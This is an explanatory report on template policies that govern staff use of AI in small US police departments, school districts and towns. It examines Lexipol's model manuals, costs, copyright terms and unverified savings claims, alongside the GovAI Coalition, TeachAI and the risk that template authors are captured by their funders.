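# Template policies for governing AI use in thousands of small organisations

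## Template policies and the organisations that use them

A template policy is a policy text that many organisations can use as written or adapt. One example is the Bozeman, Montana, police department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which sets rules for officers who use chatbots and similar software. Every page carries the copyright line of Lexipol, a private company that drafts policy manuals for police and other public safety agencies.

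Police departments, school districts, towns, courts and small firms now use AI for everyday work such as drafting reports, planning lessons and answering letters. Most of the problems that arise are ordinary mistakes, such as pasting confidential information into a public chatbot, trusting a false answer, or signing a report without reading it closely. Employers usually respond by writing rules, but writing good ones requires an understanding of the law, the software and the work. Small organisations seldom employ anyone who understands all three, so they borrow a template policy.

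People usually call a template policy a model policy when a public body or an association issues it, and the two terms mean the same thing here. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the company that builds the system. The template author drafts the template and controls later versions. It may be a company such as Lexipol, a state agency, an association, a nonprofit, an insurer or an AI vendor. An adopter is an organisation that makes the template its own formal policy, with or without changes. A deployer may not be an adopter, since its staff may use chatbots for months before anyone thinks of writing a rule.

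A template author may know a great deal about AI and privacy law but has no authority to discipline a police officer in Bozeman. The police chief has that authority, but may have nobody to draft a policy. A template has no force until a chief, school board or town council approves it, and the adopter is then responsible for the wording, whoever wrote it.

### How many deployers there are, and how small

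In the United States, separate local bodies run most policing, schooling and town government, and each can set rules for its own staff. Silva and Wintemute (2026), in *Government Organization Summary Report*, counted 91,438 local governments in 2025 for the Census Bureau. These included 19,489 municipal governments, 16,184 townships and 3,031 counties. Most of the others were special districts, which provide services such as water, libraries or fire protection.

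Three quarters of U.S. cities and towns have fewer than 5,000 residents. The regional figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026) add up to 14,624 such places out of 19,483. According to the Bureau's *America* (2020), almost 42% of places under 5,000 had fewer than 500 people in 2019, which comes to roughly 6,000 towns. A town of 400 people is unlikely to have a lawyer on staff, let alone somebody who follows AI.

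The police figures are older because the latest census of agencies with published tables is from 2018. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies with at least one full-time-equivalent sworn officer. Sworn officers have general arrest powers, and two part-timers count as one full-time equivalent. Of these agencies, 40% had fewer than 10 such officers and 69% had 24 or fewer. Of the 11,824 local police departments, a group that excludes sheriffs and state police, 5,204 (44%) had nine officers or fewer. In a 2020 survey, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (2022), that share was 46%.

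In Gardner and Scott's tables, the 5,204 smallest departments had 2,584 full-time civilian employees between them, about one for every two departments. That count includes the people who answer the phone or keep the records. In such a department, either the chief, who also goes out on patrol, would draft an AI policy or nobody would.

The National Center for Education Statistics' *NCES Data Show Public School Enrollment Held Steady Overall* (2024) lists 13,303 regular school districts in 2023–24 and another 4,212 agencies that run only charter schools. The center's earlier table, *Number and percentage distribution of regular public school districts and students*, covers 2019–20, when 2,532 of the 13,349 districts (19%) had fewer than 300 students and 6,204 (46%) had fewer than 1,000.

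These shares are based on counts of organisations, and counting people gives very different results. The 6,204 districts with fewer than 1,000 students taught about 5% of the students in regular districts, while the 288 largest districts taught 36%. Policing is similarly concentrated, with the 80 biggest agencies employing 29% of all full-time sworn officers. If every district with fewer than 1,000 students adopted a template, it would reach nearly half of the country's districts but only about one student in eighteen. Readers of a claim about a template's reach should therefore check whether it counts organisations or people. Small organisations still matter, because an invented detail in an arrest report does as much harm to a defendant in a town of 400 as to one in Chicago.

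### What an internal policy does

*Lexipol* (2018), a law review article by UCLA scholars, calls police manuals "internal regulations". This is a good description because a chief or superintendent issues policy for their own staff, whereas a legislature or city council makes law for the public.

The most basic use of a policy is to instruct staff. Bozeman's officers, for example, may use generative AI for work only from a department account, and must check the results for accuracy. The policy also gives supervisors grounds for discipline. A supervisor who wants to reprimand an officer for pasting a witness's name into a public chatbot only has to show that the officer had been given the rule and broke it. Without a written rule, the supervisor would have to argue that the officer should have known better.

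Either side in a lawsuit can also use a policy as evidence. A plaintiff can point out that an employee ignored the employer's own rule, which a jury may take as a sign of carelessness. An employer can produce the rule and the training records to show that it took care. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a person can sue a local government in the United States under federal civil rights law when its own policy or custom caused a violation of constitutional rights. An employee's misconduct alone is not enough. A city that adopts a badly drafted policy can therefore be liable where it would not have been for one officer's mistake. This helps to explain why small agencies will pay for professional drafting, and why *Lexipol* lists the company's focus on managing liability risk among its concerns. The policy that protects an agency in court may not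 be the one that best protects the people its officers stop.

When a statute requires every school district or police agency to have a written policy on some subject, formally adopting one is enough to comply, whatever happens in practice afterwards.

None of this turns the policy into law. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), for example, plainclothes officers in Washington, D.C., stopped a car for traffic violations, although their department allowed officers in unmarked cars to make such stops only in grave cases. The defendants argued that this breach helped make the stop unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, reasoning that police rules vary from place to place and constitutional protection cannot vary with them. The department could still discipline its officers, but the rule did not help the defendants.

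An employer also cannot use a policy to permit what the law forbids. Bozeman's policy expressly subjects whatever an officer does with AI to the same laws and rules that would apply without it. Generally, a resident who learns that the police broke their own AI policy has a good complaint to the chief or the council but needs some other legal ground to go to court. State law and employment contracts can give a policy more weight, and the details vary by state.

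### Four questions to ask of any template

People who promote a template tend to report only how many organisations have signed up, which covers one of four questions.

- **Uptake.** Did the organisation formally adopt a policy?
- **Completeness.** Does the adopted text contain everything that the law or the template requires?
- **Compliance.** Do people in the organisation do what the text requires of them?
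- **Outcomes.** Are the people whom the policy should protect better off?

In a hypothetical case, a state association offers 600 school districts a template with a clause that bars staff from entering students' names into any AI tool the district has not approved. If 480 boards adopt the template, uptake is 80%. Some boards cut clauses they dislike or keep an older text, so only 360 of the 480 policies contain the clause about names. Completeness is then 75% of adopters or 60% of all districts, and a report should give both figures. Compliance is the proportion of occasions on which teachers in those 360 districts keep names out of unapproved tools, since hardly any workforce obeys a rule always or never. The outcome is whether fewer student records reach people who should not have them.

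Uptake, completeness, compliance and outcomes are progressively harder to establish. A research assistant can check uptake in board minutes and completeness in the policies themselves. Checking compliance requires usage logs, interviews or an audit. Establishing outcomes requires a comparison, such as with similar districts that did not adopt the template or with the same districts before they adopted it.

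A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Careful teachers may protect students' names in a district with no policy. A district can adopt a sound policy that no teacher reads. Staff can also follow a rule that helps no one because it covers the wrong risk. For example, banning one brand of chatbot does little once the district's word processor includes the same model.

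### The cost argument, and its gaps

The economic case for templates is that they save staff time. As an illustration, if 600 school districts each spend 40 hours writing an AI policy, the total is 600 × 40 = 24,000 hours. If one author instead spends 2,000 hours, about a year's work, on a template, and each district needs 6 hours to read it, fill in the blanks and take it to the board, the total is 2,000 + 600 × 6 = 5,600 hours, a saving of more than three quarters.

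A template saves time overall once the number of adopters exceeds the hours spent writing it divided by the hours each adopter saves. Here, writing the template takes 2,000 hours and each district saves 34, so it saves time overall once 59 districts adopt it. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Each district writes its own | One template |
|---|---|---|
| 600 districts, 40 hours to draft, 6 to adopt | 24,000 hours | 5,600 hours |
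| The same, with 59 districts | 2,360 | 2,354 |
| The same as the top row, but 20 hours to adopt | 24,000 | 14,000 |
| The same as the top row, but 10 hours to draft | 6,000 | 5,600 |

Adoption across the 600 districts takes more hours in total than drafting, and an author can reduce those hours by making the text short and clear. Cutting the drafting time is a poor way to save hours. Even doubling the author's time to 4,000 hours raises the total in the top row only to 7,600, still less than a third of what the districts would spend separately.

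The 40-hour figure in the bottom row is the least certain. In 2026 a superintendent can get a plausible AI policy from a chatbot in a minute, but still has to check it against state law and persuade the board. If that takes 10 hours in all, the template saves almost nothing. The case for it would then depend on whether one text that specialists have checked is better than 600 texts that nobody has checked properly. That seems likely, but it needs different evidence.

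Without the template, many districts would probably not have written a policy. If only 200 of the 600 would have, separate drafting would have taken 8,000 hours and the template saved only 2,400, but it also gave 400 more districts a policy. The value of those 400 policies depends on how complete they are and whether the districts follow them, and the calculation includes neither.

The policy is also not adapted to local conditions. In a district of 200 students with no IT director, six hours is enough to fill in the district's name, but probably not to find out which AI tools the teachers already use or to decide who will do the work the template assigns to that post.

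Enforcement is a larger gap, because the work recurs every year. If each district spends 20 hours a year on training staff, checking logs and dealing with breaches, the 600 districts together spend 12,000 hours a year, more than twice the one-off time needed to write and adopt the template. A template author can reduce this work slightly, for instance by supplying training slides, but most of it stays with the adopter.

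A shared template can also spread a mistake to every district. Suppose that 600 districts each draft their own policy, with a one-in-ten chance of leaving out something that state law requires. About 60 policies will be defective, more or less every time. If the districts instead adopt one template, and its expert author has a one-in-fifty chance of making such a mistake, the average falls to 12. But that average comes from a small chance that all 600 districts are in breach at once and a large chance that none are. One correction can repair all 600 policies, provided that the author notices the mistake and every board approves the new version.

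## How a commercial supplier works: Lexipol and police manuals

Lexipol began as a sideline of a law firm. In the 1990s Bruce Praet, a former police officer, was a partner in a Southern California firm that defended police departments in lawsuits over shootings, dog bites and pursuits. A 1959 state law protected agencies from some damages claims over car chases if they had a written pursuit policy. Praet wrote one and recommended it to the firm's clients, who got the protection by adopting it.

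Praet then moved on to whole manuals. He and a captain from the Fullerton police turned that city's policies into a model for the rest of California, and in 1999 the town of Escalon hired the firm to write its police manual. By 2002 the firm maintained manuals for about forty agencies. In 2003 Praet moved this work into a new company, Lexipol. He founded it with Gordon Graham, a former highway patrol sergeant who had devised short daily training sessions for officers, and Dan Merkle, a business executive who ran the company until 2013.

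Much of this history comes from *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (2018), a law review article by Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz of UCLA. In late 2016 they sent public records requests to the 200 largest police and sheriff's departments in California, asking for each one's manual and records of any dealings with Lexipol. By October 2017 they had thousands of pages of manuals, contracts, emails and sales material from all 200 departments. They also interviewed company executives and read a deposition that Praet gave in a lawsuit over Lexipol's Taser policy. They did not compare Lexipol's policies with those that departments write themselves, so the article is good evidence of how the company drafts and sells its policies, but not of whether they are better or worse than the alternatives.

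### Reach and owners

Lexipol does not publish a list of its customers and refused to give one to Eagly and Schwartz (2022), so most figures for its reach are the company's own. It grew from about 40 California agencies in 2003 to 3,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies in 35 states in 2017. Eagly and Schwartz's paper, *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform*, puts the number at over 3,500 law enforcement agencies, which it describes as "over one-fifth" of American agencies in the abstract and "almost one-fifth" in the text. The second is closer, since 3,500 out of nearly 18,000 is 19%. Even that may be too high, because the 3,500 figure comes from a company press release of February 2019, and in the same year The Appeal's investigative article *Police Policy for Sale* gave a total of about 3,400 that included fire and correctional agencies.

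Lexipol's latest figure, from 2026, is much higher, at more than 12,000 customer agencies. It covers everything the company sells, including training courses and wellness apps, so a fire department that buys only the training is counted. The figure doesn't show how many police departments use the manual today.

California is the exception, because Eagly and Schwartz could count subscribers there themselves. Of the 200 departments they studied, 174 (87%) bought Lexipol's services or received them through an insurer, and 166 of these had adopted its manual. The other eight kept their own manuals and used the subscription to follow changes in policy. Two of the ten departments with 1,000 or more officers subscribed, compared with 95% of those with fewer than 100. Company executives claim that 95% of all agencies in the state are customers. That is slightly too high for police and sheriffs, because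 the share would be 94% even if all 206 of the smaller departments that Eagly and Schwartz left out were customers.

Private equity firms have owned Lexipol since 2014. *Lexipol LLC* (2022), a hostile profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, names The Riverside Company as the owner until 2021 and GTCR, a Chicago firm, after that. GTCR still owned it in 2026, when Lexipol appointed Jack Blaha as chief executive. He had run software companies serving hotels, estate agents and schools.

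In January 2021 the company also launched a manual for towns and counties, with about 50 policies on subjects such as standards of conduct, disability law and social media (Lexipol, 2021). In the launch announcement, Lexipol promised updates for changes in federal law and best practice but did not mention state law, which matters a good deal to a town clerk. The company later added a police policy on generative AI, which is listed in its *Technology and Law Enforcement*. That policy has the same title as Bozeman's and excludes AI built into facial recognition or redaction software.

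### From master text to a department's manual

Lexipol keeps what it calls a global master, a manual that follows federal standards and national practice. It makes a state master for each state by adding that state's law. A new customer fills in a questionnaire so that the wording fits the agency, for instance "deputies" in a sheriff's office and "officers" in a police department. Lexipol's staff then spend an average of ten to fifteen hours refining the text, and the customer gets a draft manual to review.

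Lexipol codes each policy in its draft as required by law, best practice or discretionary. Departments can adopt, reject or rewrite any of them, although Lexipol advises caution with the first two categories. One California official told Eagly and Schwartz that only the "law" policies were compulsory. Few states have passed laws on how police may use chatbots, so most of an AI policy probably falls into the optional part, where chiefs are freest to decide but have the least guidance.

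Someone then has to read all the policies. Lexipol's *Master Service Agreement* for a school police department in Franklin, Indiana, drawn up for 2026, provides for more than 155 of them. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 52 hours to read, not counting time spent proposing changes. Lexipol sells help with the review as a separate service.

Once the manual is in force, the subscription mainly pays for updates. Lexipol's staff analysed more than 11,500 legislative changes in 2025. When a change affects a policy, the customer gets an email, the old and new wording side by side, and notes explaining the reason, according to Lexipol's *Public Safety Policy Management Software & Compliance Solutions*. The chief can accept, reject or customise each update and send the result to staff in a few clicks. A chief with nine officers could hardly keep up with the courts and the legislature otherwise,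 so this is probably the most valuable thing Lexipol sells.

Sources disagree about whether updates overwrite a department's local changes. The notices that Eagly and Schwartz collected warned that accepting an update would replace the whole section, including any wording the department had customised. Lexipol's *Detailed Response to Indiana Law Journal*, a rebuttal of the 2022 article, says that customers can easily accept updates without losing their changes and that instructions come with every batch. Both accounts could be true, since a chief might keep the local wording by following the instructions but lose it by just clicking "accept". Any customer can test this on an unimportant section.

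The last part of the product is the Daily Training Bulletin, a two-minute exercise on a phone or computer. The officer reads a scenario of a few sentences, answers a true/false or multiple-choice question and sees which policy applies and why. Lexipol issues 360 of these a year and logs who has completed them. Executives told Eagly and Schwartz that two minutes a day comes to twelve hours a year, enough to meet some states' minimum training requirements. That total assumes the officer does one every day, including days off. California's police training commission twice declined to certify the bulletins. Its staff found no proof that officers learned anything they could apply beyond the scenario itself, and the commission objected to having no oversight of a private company's content.

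### What it costs

Lexipol's fee depends on the number of officers. Calaveras County's sheriff, with 50 deputies, paid $8,600 for the first year in one of the contracts that Eagly and Schwartz obtained. Long Beach, with 968 officers, got a quote of $64,500 a year for updates and bulletins. Cities under pressure have paid much more for custom work, including $340,000 in Baltimore in 2013 and $295,000 in New Orleans, where the federal Justice Department had required new policies after a civil rights investigation.

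Recent public records show similar sums. The Franklin agreement, an unsigned copy, totals $13,100.60 for the first year for a quantity of six, presumably officers. That includes $5,625.60 a year for the manual, bulletins, procedure guides and document storage, after a 20% discount, and a one-time implementation fee of $6,327, after a 40% discount. Online courses make up the rest. In Oregon, Umatilla County's *Request to renew Lexipol subscription* (2026) lists the sheriff's fee for the manual and bulletins as $8,645.81. At the top end, Orange County Probation Department in California asked its county board to approve up to $584,937 for June 2026 to February 2030, or about $111,000 in a full year.

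Small departments therefore pay less in total but far more per officer. Franklin is charged over $900 per officer a year and Long Beach was quoted about $67, though the packages and years differ.

Lexipol justifies its fee by comparing it with the cost of staff time, but the comparison does not fit very small departments. During negotiations with Long Beach, it put the cost of an officer at $100,000 a year or more and claimed that most small and medium-sized agencies have one officer who spends 50% to 80% of their time on the manual. On those figures, the work costs a department at least $50,000 to $80,000 a year, and almost any subscription would be cheaper. But a department of six does not give half of one officer's time to its manual. It has an old one, or one copied from a neighbour, so a subscription is an extra cost that buys a manual it would not otherwise have had.

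### Who owns the text, and who answers for it

Every page of a Lexipol manual carries the company's copyright line, even where the department has added its own material. The standard contract at the time of the 2018 study gave Lexipol the copyright in everything, which the company interpreted as including policies its customers had amended. A Lexipol contract from 2020 made the company the sole owner of any derivative work the agency prepared, and that clause stayed in force after the contract ended.

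Lexipol enforced its copyright. When the police in Tustin, California, put their manual online without the copyright line and shared parts of it with other agencies, Lexipol's chief executive wrote to the police chief to ask which agencies might be using the text, so that he could "correct the problem". His reason was that a company that ignores known violations risks losing its copyright, and with it the business.

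The San Francisco Sheriff's Department hired Lexipol to advise on a new use-of-force policy, and Lexipol insisted on owning the result. The City Attorney's office ended the relationship in a memorandum that called "ownership of copyrighted material and related derivative works language" unacceptable. San Francisco has a large legal department and could refuse Lexipol's terms. The city of Orange had rewritten many of its policies without Lexipol's help but left the company's mark on them because, it told Eagly and Schwartz, "we did not wish to fight with them".

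Lexipol has since relaxed its terms on keeping its text and restricted its use with AI. Under the *Terms and Conditions* of April 2025 and the terms of August 2026, an agency may put Lexipol's text into its own manual and keep it after the subscription ends, without further updates. The 2026 terms also allow customers to publish their final policies, but bar them from entering any Lexipol content, or anything derived from it, into a third-party generative AI tool without permission. An officer who pastes a department AI policy based on Lexipol's text into a chatbot to ask what it permits is therefore probably breaching the department's contract.

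Responsibility for mistakes has stayed with the customer throughout. The older standard contract said that Lexipol "shall have no responsibility or liability", and the company warned customers in a memo that prices would rise dramatically without that term. When one agency objected, Lexipol replied, "We only suggest content." In its 2025 terms, Lexipol promised to cover losses that arose directly and solely from its own acts or omissions, up to a year's fees. The August 2026 version limits that promise to claims that Lexipol's services infringe someone's intellectual property, and still caps its liability of any kind at a year's fees, about $13,000 in Franklin's case. The same terms name the agency as the policy maker, a designation that matters if someone sues a town over an official policy.

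In 2014 a police officer in Spokane, Washington, held Gabriel Gomez Maciel, the victim of a car crash, for nearly 90 minutes until Border Patrol agents arrived, and he spent a month in jail. City officials defended the detention, saying the department's policy, which Lexipol had written, permitted it. Gomez sued, and the city settled and changed the policy. Praet told The Appeal that the company's immigration policies had never been unconstitutional. Lexipol has since said that it completely overhauled its immigration policy in 2019 after people raised concerns about it.

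### How the company drafts

Lexipol's executives told Eagly and Schwartz that company lawyers and former police officials review statutes, court decisions, news reports, customers' comments and publications from bodies such as the Justice Department and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The lawyers worry about how a policy will look in court, while the content staff worry about danger to officers. They often disagree, and how they settle it "varies". In the deposition, Praet said the staff would "turkey shoot or brainstorm" an issue until they had a suitable response. He conceded that the company did not employ experts on particular subjects to decide what best practice was, though many of its staff had police experience.

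Hardly any of this reaches the customer. Eagly and Schwartz could find nothing about the identity or qualifications of most of the 120 employees, and the company appears to keep no record of its reasons that a court could order it to hand over. In the records from 200 departments, they found no document in which Lexipol gave the evidence for a policy or described an alternative. When a sergeant in Irvine emailed to ask where the company's definition of force came from, Lexipol promptly replied that it came from federal guidelines.

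Lexipol produces "guide sheets" with background on its policies, and in its rebuttal it cites these and the release notes as explanations of its thinking. When Eagly and Schwartz asked, a detective at one subscribing department had never heard of the guide sheets, and an executive admitted that they were a "well-kept secret". The sheet on body cameras, one of the few they saw, deals with whether officers may watch the footage before giving a statement about a shooting. It describes the question as "hotly debated" and recommends Lexipol's policy, which allows it. New York's police department also decided to allow it, and published a long report on what the public and its officers thought of the options.

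This matters more for AI than for most subjects. Someone drafting a policy on searches can work from decades of court decisions, but there are few about chatbots, so a chatbot policy has to rest on somebody's judgement about good practice. The customer needs to know whose judgement it is and what they considered.

### Selling lower legal costs

Lexipol's sales pitch centred on the risk of lawsuits. In 2015 one of its salespeople wrote to San Francisco's police chief that the department's policies were "severely outdated and insufficient", noting that its use-of-force policy dated from 1995. Lexipol emailed other departments to ask whether old policies were putting them at risk, and invited them to free online seminars. Police chiefs repeated the argument to their city councils. In Baldwin Park, the chief warned that going without an updated manual could lead to litigation against the city.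 The argument also persuaded some insurers to pay for subscriptions themselves.

Lexipol reported on one slide that Oregon customers that had "fully adopted" its programme had 45% fewer litigated claims than agencies outside it, and 48% smaller payouts. Its material for San Francisco quoted a risk management association that had seen 69% fewer litigated claims two years after adoption, with an average payout of $7,000 instead of $20,000. A 2014 press release cited a ten-year third-party study that found a 54% drop in claims.

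Lexipol attributed these results to insurance data but gave Eagly and Schwartz no dataset or study to support them. When The Appeal asked in 2019, the company supplied a one-page infographic. Its figures of 37% fewer claims and 67% lower payouts came only from Colorado. It also included the Oregon figures of 45% and 48%, this time as the change in agencies that switched to Lexipol. On the earlier slide, they had been a comparison with agencies that never joined. These are different calculations, which would be unlikely to give the same two numbers.

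Neither calculation would settle the matter. Departments that adopt a whole manual may be better run in the first place. A department that subscribes after a bad year will usually have a better one next, whatever it buys. Small departments are also seldom sued, so the number of lawsuits can change a lot by chance. Fifty of them could easily go from 11 lawsuits one year to 6 the next, a 45% fall, by chance alone. Payouts can also fall without any change in how officers behave, because the log of who has read which policy helps a city's lawyers show that it trained its staff.

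Praet plausibly reasons that an agency whose rules match current law must be less exposed to liability. Schwartz told The Appeal that the savings claim might be true but that nobody outside the company could verify it. An insurer that covers both subscribers and similar non-subscribers could test it properly. Until one publishes that test, a chief can justify the subscription by the updates, but should not budget for lower legal costs.

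### The public alternative

From the 1960s, legal scholars including Anthony Amsterdam and Kenneth Culp Davis argued for a different process, in which police departments would make rules much as government agencies do, by publishing a draft, inviting comments from the people affected and then deciding. The main aim was to guide officers' everyday choices, such as whom to stop and when to arrest. Later writers added that drafters should use research on the effects of different policies.

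Some departments do work like this. Camden County's police in New Jersey posted a draft body-camera policy online and collected views through a questionnaire, two public forums and focus groups of officers. They then revised the draft and published a report on the changes. Los Angeles has a board of five civilians that analyses police policy and meets in public.

The public has no part in Lexipol's process before the text reaches the department. Departments can consult residents afterwards, and Praet told The Appeal that the company encourages this. But a department that subscribes to save time is unlikely to use the time it saves to hold public forums. Berkeley, California, has had a civilian commission reviewing police policy since 1973. In 2018 the police department began replacing its own orders with Lexipol's, and members of the commission were overwhelmed by hundreds of pages. The department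 replied that it had kept some of the commission's language and would make other adjustments.

In its rebuttal, Lexipol answers the charge of standardisation by saying that the average customer modifies 21% of the roughly 2,000 sections in the police manual, over 400 in all, so customising can hardly be difficult. This is useful evidence that not all departments adopt the text unchanged, but it would be stronger if the company had separated changes of substance from changes of job titles, or large departments from small ones. The company also rejects the 2022 article's central accusation, that it resists tighter limits on police use of force.

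Eagly and Schwartz are less hostile to Lexipol in 2018 than the title of their later paper suggests. They describe the service as valuable, especially for departments without the resources to write policies, and accept that customers may well have more complete and up-to-date manuals than they would have produced alone. They also credit Lexipol with getting written policies into thousands of separate agencies, which two generations of reformers had failed to do. This seems to be what matters most for the smallest departments. In a town with five officers, the realistic alternative is an old binder, and a public process on the Camden model would take more hours than the force can spare. Eagly and Schwartz suggest a less demanding process, in which a local committee approves the policies at a public meeting. A council could do this for the few policies that residents care about, including AI,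 and leave the uniform regulations to the chief.

### Other suppliers

Lexipol has had little competition in policing, and some agencies have named it their "sole source" for policy manuals, which can let them skip competitive bidding. That has begun to change in Minnesota. In *Approval for Contract for Services with LETAC Policies360*, police chief Markham (2026) asked the Columbia Heights city council to switch its police department to a product from a division of a Minnesota law firm, whose lawyers review the policies. Markham said that Lexipol had been the only company known to offer the service in 2021, that its price was rising by about 6.5% a year, and that its new online platform was harder to use.

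The department paid Lexipol $15,167.73 in 2025. Policies360 would cost $17,084 in the first year, including set-up, then $13,791 in the second, rising by about 5% a year until 2030. If Lexipol's price had kept rising at the same rate, switching would save about $15,000, or one-sixth, over five years. The Grand Rapids Police Department, also in Minnesota, proposed to subscribe to Policies360 for $13,191 in the first year and planned to pay for it from the state's reimbursement for police training.

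Lexipol's 2026 terms let a former customer keep its adopted policies but restrict uploading them to other companies' platforms, except as needed to publish them. The wording doesn't make clear whether a department that changes supplier may load its existing manual into the new supplier's software, so it is worth getting a written answer before signing with either company.

Neola, a private company, sells school boards template policies and regular updates in several states, mostly in the Midwest, and state school board associations offer similar subscriptions. This resembles Lexipol's arrangement, except that an elected board normally votes on each policy in public, so residents at least have a chance to object.

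For private firms, the nearest equivalent is compliance software from companies such as Vanta and Drata. Customers usually buy it to pass a security audit, often because a large client has demanded one. The subscription includes template policies and tools that collect evidence for the auditor. This goes further than a police manual, because the same vendor supplies both the rule and the record that staff followed it. If some of that record comes already filled in, such as the minutes of a risk review, a small firm can have a complete file for a meeting that never took place. An auditor who looks only at the file will not notice, so anyone relying on the audit should ask whether the auditor spoke to the staff.

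## Choosing who writes the template

A police chief can buy a template from a company such as Lexipol, but many other organisations can get one free from a source such as a state education department or a group of cities. Someone always pays for the drafting and expects something in return, which affects the clauses the author finds hard to write.

| Author | Who pays | Who can change the text | To whom the author answers | What the author gains |
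|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial supplier | Subscribers, sometimes their insurers | The company; each customer can edit its own copy | Its owners and paying customers | Renewed subscriptions |
| State agency | Taxpayers | Agency staff, sometimes after public comment | The governor, the legislature and the courts | Fewer queries from local bodies, and proof that it acted |
| Coalition of public bodies | Member agencies, mostly in staff time, plus grants | Committees of members | Member agencies and, through them, their residents | A text its members can use, and more weight with vendors |
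| Nonprofit | Foundations, companies and other donors | Its staff and partner organisations | Its board and donors | Influence, and a case for the next grant |
| Professional association | Members' dues, conference fees, sponsors | Committees of members | Its members | Membership, and a say in what counts as good practice |
| AI vendor | The vendor, which recovers the cost in its prices | The vendor, often when the product changes | Its owners, and customers under their contracts | Easier sales, and duties that fall on the user |

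The adopter answers for the wording in court whoever drafted it, so the fourth column covers only the author. None of the six answers directly to the people a policy should protect. A state agency comes closest because voters can remove the governor, although few people choose a governor based on the wording of a chatbot policy. A company or association has much more reason to please police chiefs, who can cancel a subscription or membership, than the people officers stop.

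Insurers, which already pay for some Lexipol subscriptions, could write templates too. Insurers gain when claims fall, so their templates would probably be careful about anything people sue over. Insurers have little reason to address harms that rarely reach court, such as a teacher wrongly accusing a pupil of using AI.

A state agency is the natural author when the rules depend on state law. Ohio's education department, for example, has written a model policy for its districts. Small police departments have fewer public bodies to turn to for a template. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* proposes that the U.S. Department of Justice do some of the evaluation of AI products centrally.

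Professional associations know their members' work well, but they may share their advice only with members. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026) is behind a login. Clerks in towns that have not joined cannot read it, and neither can residents who want to know where their town's policy came from, though journalists can ask for access.

### The GovAI Coalition

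The best-known coalition of public bodies formed because companies were reluctant to tell governments how their AI products used data and protected privacy. The city of San José, California, had this problem when it questioned companies in 2023, and so did other governments. About 50 agencies joined the coalition's first meeting in November 2023, according to its web page, *Government AI Coalition*, and it published its first templates on 13 March 2024.

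The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) lists seven products from those four months. They include a short AI policy for a city council to approve, a longer manual for the staff who carry it out, a plan for handling incidents, and contract documents for vendors. The working group chairs came from governments such as San Antonio, San Diego and Colorado's Department of Revenue, and did the work on top of their normal jobs. A team of five in San José organised the work. By then the coalition had more than 400 members from over 150 agencies.

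Only government agencies can vote for the board or sit on it. Charities and universities can attend the working groups, and companies can attend some of the groups' meetings. This is a reasonable way to hear from vendors without giving them control. Vendors may still have influence, because a vendor's engineer may well know more about the subject than anyone else in the room.

By April 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, but membership is easier to get than uptake. In 2024 the coalition aimed to have 100 agencies adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025, and to have 200 completed vendor fact sheets by then. Its slides from August 2025 list "50+" fact sheets. Vendors were evidently still reluctant to complete them, even with hundreds of agencies asking.

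On 7 April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The city expected the change to take about nine months, with another organisation handling the coalition's money in the meantime, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. Other foundations were interested in paying for the work but reluctant to do so while a government ran it, according to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight. A board member from San Diego also said the coalition relied on volunteers and needed dedicated staff. A $150,000 grant for the coalition, made in 2025 and listed in the Packard Foundation's *City of San Jose*, is paying for the change.

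The new arrangement also changes whom the coalition answers to. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that board members will serve as individuals rather than representatives of their cities, and that the coalition plans to raise money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Public records laws generally cover city governments but not private nonprofits, so residents may find it harder to see how a clause came about. The coalition may also soon depend on money from some of the vendors whose refusal to answer questions led to its creation.

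A sponsor would not necessarily get any say over the text. But when a member of the public asked the GovAI Coalition whether anyone would check its work for conflicts of interest, it replied that it reported on its work online, held public meetings and had government practitioners in charge. It did not mention a check. That may have been enough for volunteers on city salaries, but an organisation that takes sponsors' money needs a written rule on conflicts of interest.

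### TeachAI

TeachAI is probably the most influential author of AI policy templates for schools. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching, launched it in 2023 with the testing organisation ETS, the International Society for Technology in Education, Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. TeachAI wrote its main product, a toolkit of sample guidance, with Code.org and Digital Promise, another education nonprofit.

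*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools. Of these 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, as many as cite the U.S. Department of Education. Code.org and Digital Promise each appear in 16. Some states also reproduce TeachAI's wording almost unchanged. A state that cites TeachAI, Code.org and Digital Promise may appear to have consulted three independent experts, but the three wrote one toolkit together.

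Code.org has received much of its money from technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products to schools. Memon and colleagues cite *Coding Kids*, a 2026 book by the journalist Natasha Singer, on how such companies and the groups they fund shaped what children learn about computers. A superintendent who copies TeachAI's toolkit should know about this funding, though a donation to Code.org is not a payment for a clause in the toolkit, and the toolkit may still be good for schools.

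The states' lists of contributors would not show this. The 22 documents that name contributors give an employer for 491 people, of whom 71% work for schools, districts or the state education department and only 8% for nonprofits. Yet 21 of those documents cite a nonprofit, while only seven list one as a contributor. TeachAI's influence comes mainly through its text, so a state could collect a conflict-of-interest form from everyone on its drafting panel and learn nothing about TeachAI's donors.

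### Capture, and how it could happen

Capture means that a template serves its author's or funders' interests at the expense of the adopters or the people affected. It is easy to suspect but hard to prove, since an author with something to gain may still write a good clause. A town has a reason to object if a template commits it to an expensive product, but neither the town nor the author is likely to object if the template protects the town from lawsuits by leaving residents with less protection.

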